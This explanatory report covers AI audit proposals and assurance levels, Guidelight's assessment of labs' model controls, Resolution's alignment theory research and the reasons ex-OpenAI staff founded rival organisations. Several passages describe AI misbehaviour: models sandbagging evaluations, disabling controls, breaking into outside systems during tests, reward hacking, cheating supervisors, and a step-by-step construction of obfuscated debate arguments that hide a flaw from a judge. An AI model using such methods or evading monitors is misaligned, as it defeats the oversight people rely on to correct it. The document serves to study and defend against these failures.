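An auditor therefore has to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. If hardware records show that a company's chips did far more computation than its known models required, the company may have trained another model without telling anyone. Governance covers who decides whether to release a model, how staff handle incidents, and whether the company follows its written rules. The evidence might include meeting notes, decision logs and interviews. Auditors might also examine versions of models with their safeguards removed to see what could happen if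 the safeguards failed.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company shows and how long the audit lasts. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access given at the levels below it. In the table, an API is the interface through which outside software uses a model.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
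|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, failure to follow written policies, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
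| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, detailed records of chip use, any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, sites visited at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

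At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness but largely assume that the company is honest. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for deception. AAL-4 would give enough confidence to support an international agreement, such as one between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

The proposal recommends that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading developers move up to AAL-2 soon. Audits at AAL-1 already existed, and Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure of both dates.

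### One safety claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that none of its AI systems can reliably help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one system through the API for three weeks, with its safety filters on and then off. The proposal's sample conclusion for such an audit is that the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That conclusion is much narrower than the company's claim. A better prompt might have brought out the ability, and the company might have a stronger model that it never mentioned.

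At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own hacking tests, look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and confirm that customers use the same model. The auditor could then report that the company had tested this system properly and not picked only the favourable results, but could not rule out a hidden model.

At AAL-3, the auditor could examine every model and compare the list of models with the records of chip use. If the records showed no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, the auditor could report on the company as a whole, which is what the original claim was about. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a reader who suspects the company of falsifying the records. Auditors would check the hardware for tampering, arrive without warning, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing. Several independent teams would have to reach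 the same result.

The higher levels do more to expose a dishonest company than to improve the hacking tests. Even an honest developer may not know everything its model can do, and Barnes had no systematic way to rule out a trick that nobody had tried. Greater access helps because auditors can study the model's internals or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. But an AAL-4 conclusion about cyberattacks would still be limited by the quality of the best tests available at the time.

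### Who would make companies agree

When Brundage launched AVERI, nobody was forcing labs to accept any of this. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules". He hoped customers, insurers, investors and the law would put pressure on them.

Businesses that buy AI could insist on an audit before trusting a model with important work, and one audit could spare thousands of them from doing their own checks. Governments could do the same when they buy systems for health care or defence. Brundage and colleagues admit that such demands give no leverage over a developer with little interest in selling to businesses, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise products for outside customers.

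Insurers could require an audit before covering a lab or a business that depends on its models. Some have instead started to exclude harms caused by AI from their policies, which often requires government permission. Under the proposal, governments would decide on requests for permission quickly, so that businesses know whether they have cover and can look for a specialist policy if they don't. It also concedes that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. This is a large concession because the risks of development include the disasters that worry many safety researchers most.

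Investors have a more direct interest. If a publicly traded lab skipped audits and a safety failure then lowered its share price, the lab could face lawsuits or action by the US financial regulator. Companies preparing to go public therefore have a reason to hire auditors before anything goes wrong, although investors may care more about the share price than about harm to outsiders.

A law could cover every developer above a chosen threshold. It would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, a risk while audits are voluntary and cost money. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want mostly private auditors working under public supervision. They doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over oversight.

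But a law requiring audits would not settle what auditors should check. Existing rules generally require a company to have a safety policy but let the company decide much of its content. An auditor could then truthfully confirm that a lab had followed a very weak policy.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

The fees in the table are rough estimates, but even the highest are small for companies that raise billions of dollars at a time. The staff time and disclosure that a deep audit requires may deter companies more than the fee.

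Outside auditors could leak a lab's trade secrets or information that would help criminals. Brundage and his colleagues argue that companies already manage this risk during mergers, when a small team examines confidential files in a closed-off "clean room". AI auditors could likewise work at the lab, on computers it controls and under strict confidentiality agreements. Special hardware could also run an auditor's tests on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that customers do not use. The tests also need to stay secret because a company that sees them could train its model to pass.

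The company's board would receive the full audit report, while the public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could draw unfavourable conclusions. These rules would have helped METR, which had to publish its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence blacked out.

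Finding auditors may be harder. The work requires technical skill and knowledge of governance, and labs can offer people with both far more money. Brundage told Kahn that he pictured "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. The proposal also suggests training academics, including graduate students, and creating a professional accreditation system.

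Many of the people best qualified to audit the labs also own shares in them. Under the proposal, lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company they audit, but other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice, a problem Barnes had with her OpenAI equity. Auditors might also avoid the riskiest systems for fear that a lab would sue them over an unfavourable report. The proposal would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, but would limit that protection so that someone remains liable if an audited system causes harm.

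### Who pays the auditors, and who checks them

The accounting scandal that brought down the American energy company Enron is a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment must never depend on the audit's result, but accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. A firm would need at least seven equal-sized clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier labs willing to hire it. The proposal suggests either a higher limit or auditors who also do other kinds of work. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 it requires someone other than the company to pay. At the two levels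 it recommends for now, the company can still pay its own auditor.

The proposal's other safeguard is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. This nonprofit would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did bad work. Governments would approve its standards, and its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

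By September 2026, the labs were exploring a standards body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described plans for self-regulation based on the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned that American body as a useful precedent. How closely the labs' version matches their idea will depend mainly on who appoints its board and whether a government can reject its standards.

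In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is a good one. An evaluator can cause the kind of accident it was hired to help prevent. In 2026, models from Anthropic and Meta broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, and both companies blamed Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, for mistakenly giving the models access to the internet.

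Audits also go out of date quickly. Krywko observed in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The proposal would attach conditions to every finding, such as the model's version and safety settings, and suspend the finding when any of those conditions changed. Automatic monitoring would check for such changes, while auditors would revisit slower-changing matters like governance once or twice a year. This would stop a company from advertising an outdated result, but it would not give auditors better tests for the new model.

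Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Under the AVERI proposal, auditors who find problems recommend fixes and tell the board. If the company ignores them, somebody else must refuse to buy, insure, fund or license the system. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs good standards and strong reasons to comply with them.

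### Guidelight

In May 2026 Steven Adler, one of the proposal's co-authors, and Page Hedley founded a nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, to work on the missing standards. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, and in 2025 helped organise an open letter opposing the company's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit. Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in November 2024, a few weeks after Brundage. When he announced his departure the following January, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

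Guidelight began with two standards for AI companies. It also wrote a report for SpaceX investors on the safety practices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which SpaceX now owns. Guidelight was trying to use the investor pressure that Brundage had described, since a serious failure at xAI could cost SpaceX's shareholders money.

In August 2026 Guidelight assessed whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI could control their models. According to Nolan, it checked whether each company monitors its models' activity, tests its warning systems, and can block or shut down risky behaviour. No company had fully implemented any of these basic safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, Google had the most detailed plans for future controls, and Meta and xAI were well behind on most criteria.

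All five companies were better at spotting trouble than at preventing or containing it. Guidelight's researchers warned that a misbehaving model might disable the controls, or that a burst of attacks might overwhelm them. The researchers also found little public evidence that most of the companies had planned and rehearsed what to do if something went badly wrong. Adler told Nolan that a tragedy was "sadly predictable" unless the companies took prevention seriously.

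Recent incidents suggest that detection is not very strong either. Anthropic learned only months later that its agents had broken into three companies in April. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that ordinary monitoring tools had sometimes missed what was happening, and that the firm's incidents were discovered only through a deeper study of the records.

Guidelight's assessment used only documents that the companies had published, so it would not qualify even as an AAL-1 audit. A low score might mean that a company lacks a safeguard or that it has not described one. The researchers answer that this secrecy is itself a problem, because the companies are asking the public to trust increasingly independent systems while revealing little about how they control them. That criticism is fair, but the secrecy also makes the ranking a less reliable guide to the companies' safety. Meta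 or xAI could raise its score by publishing a good description of controls it already has, and Guidelight would need inside access to check whether they work.

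## Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Guidelight assesses the safeguards labs use on their current models. Nobody knows whether any of those safeguards would hold for a superintelligent model, and Geoffrey Irving's Resolution works on that problem.

### From OpenAI to government

Irving has a doctorate in computational physics and once worked on simulations at Pixar. He joined OpenAI in 2017 after working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He told 80,000 Hours that by 2018 he thought language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could lead all the way to AGI. He promised Amodei a document making that case and wrote it early the next year. In his essays about his career, he explains why he later went into government, but not why he left OpenAI for DeepMind.

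In about 2022, Irving's colleagues at DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions acceptably, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Experiences like this are part of why Irving, unlike Amodei, doubts that good behaviour will carry over reliably to new situations.

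By the time Irving joined the UK institute in 2024, he thought safety research was moving too slowly to keep up with AI. Every technical approach still had important gaps, and researchers had known about many of them for years. He wrote that most people at the labs meant well, but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He told the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo that even labs that wanted to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Because the science might not be ready in time, he decided to work on coordination between labs and governments instead. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

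At the institute he worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. He also advised on policy, and in his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. He found that other governments paid much more attention to results from METR and similar groups when the institute presented them alongside its own. By the end, according to *Reflections on AISI*, he was spending about 80% of his time advising across the institute's research and 20% on alignment.

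He now thinks many safety researchers at labs should make a similar move. He argues that because labs already employ a lot of safety researchers, one more adds less there than at a government body or a nonprofit. He accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

### The case for a new organisation

Irving's family reasons for leaving the institute explain his move to California, but he could have gone back to a lab there. When he and his co-founders launched their nonprofit, then called Sequent, in June 2026, they gave two reasons for staying independent. First, they thought lab safety research had narrowed to too few approaches, and that anyone who joined a lab to try something else would get drawn into urgent work on current models. Second, they wrote that "we might need to yell", and they could do that more loudly from outside a lab if their research turned up only obstacles.

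Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the founders came from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced a new name, Resolution, because a friend's startup had launched as Sequent a month earlier. The new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to a technique for untangling awkward shapes in geometry.

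Sequent's founders argue in their launch post that the labs' experimental work is unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligent model is trained, that it will behave well. Labs mostly fix problems as they find them, and though the fixes may work, nobody can say when they will stop working. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a model's good behaviour in training and testing will continue on long tasks in the outside world, where nobody can control the conditions.

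Such a reason could come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning, or from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs for long enough on enough data. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to do so. It hopes to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about training, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. The plan is sensible, though the assumptions may fail in exactly the cases where the guarantee matters.

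The founders do not think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they chose several. The initial areas include learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations (the theory of how reasoning agents work) and "personas", the consistent characters that models pick up from human writing. Work in one area might fill gaps in another. For example, a debate game may be safe when both sides play perfectly, but that doesn't help if training never gets them to play that well. Learning theory could help predict whether it will.

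### Studying a model nobody has built

Irving describes three ways to "buy the future", by which he means learning about superintelligence before it arrives.

Labs mostly study the closest thing to a superintelligent system that they can train. The results are real, but they come from models that people can still supervise. Irving pointed out that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial debate before their accuracy decays, whereas people can argue for hours. Researchers may learn little from such short exchanges about how superintelligent systems would debate.

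A researcher can instead design a small experiment around one problem that might appear later. The board game Go illustrates the kind of problem Irving has in mind. If a Go program trains long enough against a fixed, weak opponent, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a good amateur player, has noticed his own game getting worse after too many matches against weak players. People supervising a superintelligent model would be like the weak opponent, and the model could learn whatever gets past them.

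He has also suggested training a small model along many branching paths and saving perhaps 1,000 versions of it. Researchers could then see where in training the model turns towards good or bad behaviour, and test whether a different algorithm changes the outcome.

The third way is to write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out whether a safety method would succeed on it. Irving would like a very simple model of a lab's training process, in which a system learns from human text, then repeatedly generates its own data and trains on it. A good model should reproduce some odd experimental results. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to praise dictators. In another, a language model that favored owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. Irving suspects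 that both happen because traits in human writing are correlated, so changing one shifts others.

Researchers using small experiments or mathematical models have to guess which features of superintelligence matter, so Resolution would want labs to try its more promising ideas on large models.

### How an obfuscated argument works

Irving's main example of an obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a tangled argument with a hidden flaw. Such arguments defeated Barnes's debate rules at OpenAI, and Barnes and Christiano explained how to build one in *Debate update*.

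Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, X. The debater picks another statement, B, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two new claims:

1. If B is true, then X is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then X is true.

Together the two claims imply X. Since X is false, exactly one of them must be false. It is claim 1 if B is true and claim 2 if B is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether B is true cannot tell which claim to attack.

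The debater then splits each new claim in the same way. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one.

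In a debate in ordinary language, the dishonest debater chooses substantive claims about the subject that an honest person might plausibly make. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater replies that anyone who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

The judge can't solve this by siding with the doubter, because a dishonest debater could raise the same vague doubt about a long, entirely correct argument. Checking individual steps doesn't easily separate a dishonest argument from a correct one, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also right. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct hard-to-distinguish arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

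This badly weakens the original case for debate. The 2018 theorem covered every problem in PSPACE, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust debate only for problems in a class called MA, whose answers have proofs short enough to write out in full and check efficiently, with some help from random choices. Experts are often rightly confident of things they could never prove to a layperson step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience.

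Amplification, another form of scalable oversight, has the same weakness. A model breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. If it cannot answer some of the easier questions reliably, a bad breakdown can look just like a good one. Irving thinks any such method has a good chance of having this problem once models go beyond what people can supervise.

### Progress since the experiments

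One early remedy was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. This prevents obfuscation but gives up the main attraction of debate, that a judge needs to look at only a small part of a large argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If a flaw is hidden from both debaters, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover's argument loses because the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

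Some correct arguments lose as well. If a correct proof has 1,000 steps that must all hold, an estimator who gives each step a 99.9% chance is only slightly off on each. But if the doubts are independent, those estimates give the whole proof only about a 37% chance of being right. The method therefore works only when the prover can find a "stable" argument, one that small changes in these probabilities would not overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got the definition of stability wrong at first, which left an error in their main theorem. Three of them found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

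Four of Irving's co-authors improved on the method that October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, the second debater either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the argument's claims to examine further. Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and the first debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies. The second debater can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the first debater had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one lie could have changed the result, and the second debater could have objected that the argument was too fragile.

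The saving grows when each paper's claims rest on further claims of the same kind. With three such layers, a complete check would cover 970,299 claims. A random path down through the layers has at least a one-in-64 chance of ending at a lie, so following 300 random paths would catch a dishonest debater about 99% of the time.

The new protocol covers the same problems as the earlier one but gives stronger guarantees. It works on each individual question, whereas the older method worked only on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. Barnes and Christiano had suspected that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were small or robust,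 and this result largely supports that. They also believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither. To help with those decisions, researchers will have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two ways of training models on mathematics with an AI judge. When the researchers trained a single model to please the judge, its scores kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, scores and accuracy both rose, but accuracy eventually levelled off below what training on known correct answers could achieve. The researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell good reasoning from persuasive reasoning on questions without a clear answer, the ones that most need scalable oversight.

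In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game and ran into misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The choice of judge also matters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who were unsure before a debate gained the most from it. Experiments that use weak AI models in place of human judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

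### A $160 million grant

At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. It then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at first. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

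Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety. It is nearly as much as the $168 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 to all its technical AI safety, security and field-building work.

Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers, access to AI models that can help with the research, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It will not do large training runs. Salaries will be well above those at universities and most nonprofits, though it will not try to match the equity that labs offer. A small part of the base grant will go to researchers elsewhere and to shared tools.

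### The risk in automating alignment research

Much of the computing budget is for automation. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. People would choose the definitions and questions, and models would search for proofs and counterexamples. He hopes the mathematics is fairly shallow, in which case six months or a year might be enough for real progress on some problems.

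*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper Irving co-wrote, argues that developers can correct mistakes in capabilities more easily than mistakes in alignment, even if both are equally common. If automated research produces a weak model, the developer eventually notices and tries again. If it produces a superintelligent model with the wrong goals, there may be no second attempt.

Jeremy Gillen joined Resolution with four other researchers to start an agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he wrote that the organisation's work on automation might also improve AI capabilities, leaving less time to solve alignment. His best guess was that Resolution would only make good use of existing models and avoid research that might improve them in general. He added that his team was not endorsing everything else the organisation did.

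The launch post offers some support for that guess. It describes fairly mundane early plans, such as better prompts for existing coding agents and tools that let one model check another's work. Resolution also intends to publish openly, subject to a review for dual-use results, which could do harm as well as good. But the post does not say what would fail the review, and the line may be hard to draw. A reliable system for automating mathematical research or a better theory of how neural networks learn would also be useful to a lab. Labs can afford to build such tools themselves, so Resolution might not speed them up much, but Irving still faces a version of the trade-off that made him uneasy about safety work inside labs.

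Gillen thinks delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety work. He expects most of that work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon. Irving thinks superintelligence may well arrive within two or three years and wants developers to slow down now. He estimates that getting fewer than ten people to agree would be enough.

Irving is still more hopeful about the research than some critics. In August 2026, at a conference on alignment theory, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky held that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving raised his hand high to show that he strongly disagreed, using a signal the two had agreed on.

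## What separated them from those who founded rival labs

Irving and Dario Amodei worked together on AI safety at OpenAI. Irving later co-founded a nonprofit that plans no large training runs, while Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models. Amodei and the other lab founders have publicly explained why they founded labs, and their reasons help show what the nonprofit founders turned down.

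### Anthropic's case for building models

Seven people left OpenAI together to start Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused research bet" by people who had mostly worked together before and already agreed about AI research and safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as safety plus scaling (making models larger and training them with more data and computing power). They had been pursuing it inside OpenAI, and wanted an organisation that made every strategic decision with it in mind.

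Their argument starts from the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons. The most serious problems may appear only when models are close to human level. Some safety methods, including debate, work only if a model is capable enough to carry them out. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from experiments on them.

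Dario Amodei thought models' abilities might jump suddenly as they approached human level, and he wanted to study earlier jumps as small-scale versions of that one. He gave the example of arithmetic. As models grow, their average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. But a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the sum right 70% or 80% of the time.

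Training frontier models takes a lot of capital. Daniela Amodei said it was becoming almost prohibitively expensive, and her brother said that frontier research had moved from universities to companies because it depended so much on scale. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the first $124 million it raised on "computationally-intensive research".

Raising capital in turn requires products, but the founders were initially vaguer about this. Dario Amodei expected to concentrate on research at first. He and his sister Daniela made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with legal protection if it puts a stated public mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Daniela Amodei explained that if Anthropic thought a language model was unsafe, it could do more research on the model instead of selling it, and shareholders could not sue over the lost profit. Because Anthropic was still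 a for-profit company, it could also sell products later. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic now depends on commercial success. It published its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

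The last part of the argument is that a careful developer can influence the others. Dario Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should build models reasonably close to the state of the art, without racing ahead or adding to the hype, and should set a good example. He thought laws worked best when they formalised practices that companies, academics and nonprofits had already found to be good. Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe, which dealt constantly with regulation, and she noticed that an AI company that wanted to be careful had no clear guidelines to follow. *Core views* also says that Anthropic planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, so the lab's own strategy included the kind of work Barnes was doing.

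Research on debate depends less on frontier models than *Core views* claims. The paper says that researchers cannot explore and prove out such methods on smaller models. They do need a frontier model to show that debate works on one. But Barnes and her colleagues learned why debate might fail without using any model. They found its most stubborn problem, the obfuscated argument, by having people play every part.

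Irving doubts that labs make full use of their influence. He told 80,000 Hours that one lab slowing down alone might bring a general slowdown a lot closer. No lab's chief executive wants to hear this, he said, and they want to slow down only if others do too. He grants that their position has some merit but also finds it very convenient for them. A month after the share filing, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for other labs to do the same.

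### Safe Superintelligence's shorter argument

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross. Their founding statement named safe superintelligence as the company's only goal and only product. They said the company would improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that having no other product would free its staff from short-term commercial pressure.

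Sutskever and his co-founders agreed with Anthropic's founders that they had to build models and needed capital to do it, but they rejected the idea that raising it required selling products along the way. Investors gave them $1 billion that September, when the company had about ten staff, which showed that a founder of Sutskever's standing could start a lab without revenue. The statement has much less about influencing other developers than Anthropic's documents do. It treats safety as an engineering problem to solve alongside capabilities, which leaves little reason to consider working on safety without building models.

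### The founders compared

| Founder and organisation | Role at the old lab | Colleagues who left with them | Planned work | Own frontier model needed? | Stated reason | First funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI vice-presidents, for research and for safety and policy | Five at first, at least nine by June 2021 | Training large models and studying their safety | Yes | An organisation wholly committed to scaling plus safety | $124 million |
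| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI chief scientist | Daniel Levy | Building a safe superintelligence | Yes | Freedom from product cycles and commercial pressure | $1 billion |
| Paul Christiano, ARC (2021) | Head of OpenAI's alignment team | None; ARC began with him alone | Alignment theory | No | More time for theory | $265,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| Beth Barnes, METR (began in 2022 as ARC Evals) | OpenAI alignment researcher | None; she joined Christiano at ARC | Testing other developers' models | No, but access to theirs | Keeping dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise | Began inside ARC |
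| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2024) | OpenAI governance researcher | None | Scenario forecasts | No | Lost confidence in OpenAI's sense of responsibility | Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor |
| Miles Brundage, AVERI (2026) | OpenAI senior adviser on readiness for AGI | None | Designing outside audits | No | Freedom to publish, and less bias | $7.5 million |
| Steven Adler and Page Hedley, Guidelight (2026) | OpenAI safety researcher; OpenAI policy and ethics adviser | None; they left years apart | Safety standards | No | Adler was alarmed by the pace of AI | – |
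| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution (2026) | Led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Colleagues from the UK institute | Theory and small experiments | No | More varied research, and freedom to raise the alarm | $160 million |

The figure of at least nine colleagues comes from AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

Eight organisations are too few to support firm conclusions, and the cases are not independent. Nearly all of the founders came from OpenAI, and Barnes's project began inside Christiano's. Their motives are also self-reported, often long after they left. Christiano gave his reasons about three months after leaving. Anthropic published its full argument for frontier models more than two years after its founders left OpenAI, when it had a model to release. People who resign have reasons to be polite. When Sutskever left OpenAI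 in May 2024, he said he was confident that its leaders would build safe AGI. He had voted to remove its chief executive six months earlier, and he launched a competitor a month after leaving.

The founders' choices are better evidence than their accounts of those choices. Several plausible explanations fit some of these choices, but none fits every founder.

### Whether the work needed a frontier model

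Christiano's work is the clearest case of research that did not need a frontier model. He could test ARC's early ideas on paper in an afternoon. Well before his colleagues started leaving OpenAI, he had expected to return to theory. He chose the work first, and a nonprofit suited it. Kokotajlo's forecasts and Brundage's audit proposals didn't require training a model either. At Anthropic, by contrast, Daniela Amodei described model training as a central pillar, with safety research winding around it like a helix.

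Some people whose work did not need a frontier model still helped to found a lab. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, whereas Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, also co-founded Anthropic, although Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that universities could do some of that research without large models.

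Barnes, by contrast, needs access to the newest models, but they have to belong to somebody else. If METR trained its own frontier models, it would be evaluating its competitors, and labs would have a good reason to deny it access. The same applies to the auditors Brundage wants.

Researchers also disagree about which work needs a frontier model. Irving assumed until 2023 that most worthwhile safety research did, but he has since changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that labs do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and they are constantly rewarded for running them. He accepts that labs may be right to keep relying on experiments, but he thinks somebody should also prepare in case experiments stop being a good guide once models pass human level.

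### Whether good behaviour carries over

Irving and Amodei argued about this at OpenAI's blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew. Irving expected something like a phase change between human-level AI and superintelligence, and thought nobody could know beforehand whether a model's behaviour would then jump in a good or bad direction.

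The disagreement affects where a safety researcher should work. If Amodei was right, each new model provides good evidence about the next, so a lab is the best place to study it. Access to the newest model is much less useful if Irving was right, because even that model has not yet gone through the change that matters.

Irving expects the labs to train good character into their models, use models to supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour, and he told 80,000 Hours that this could work. A model that starts out close enough to good behaviour might supervise its own training well enough to correct small errors and steadily improve, while one that starts a little further away might learn to cheat its supervisors more and more. Nobody knows how close a model must start, or whether today's training methods allow the good outcome at all.

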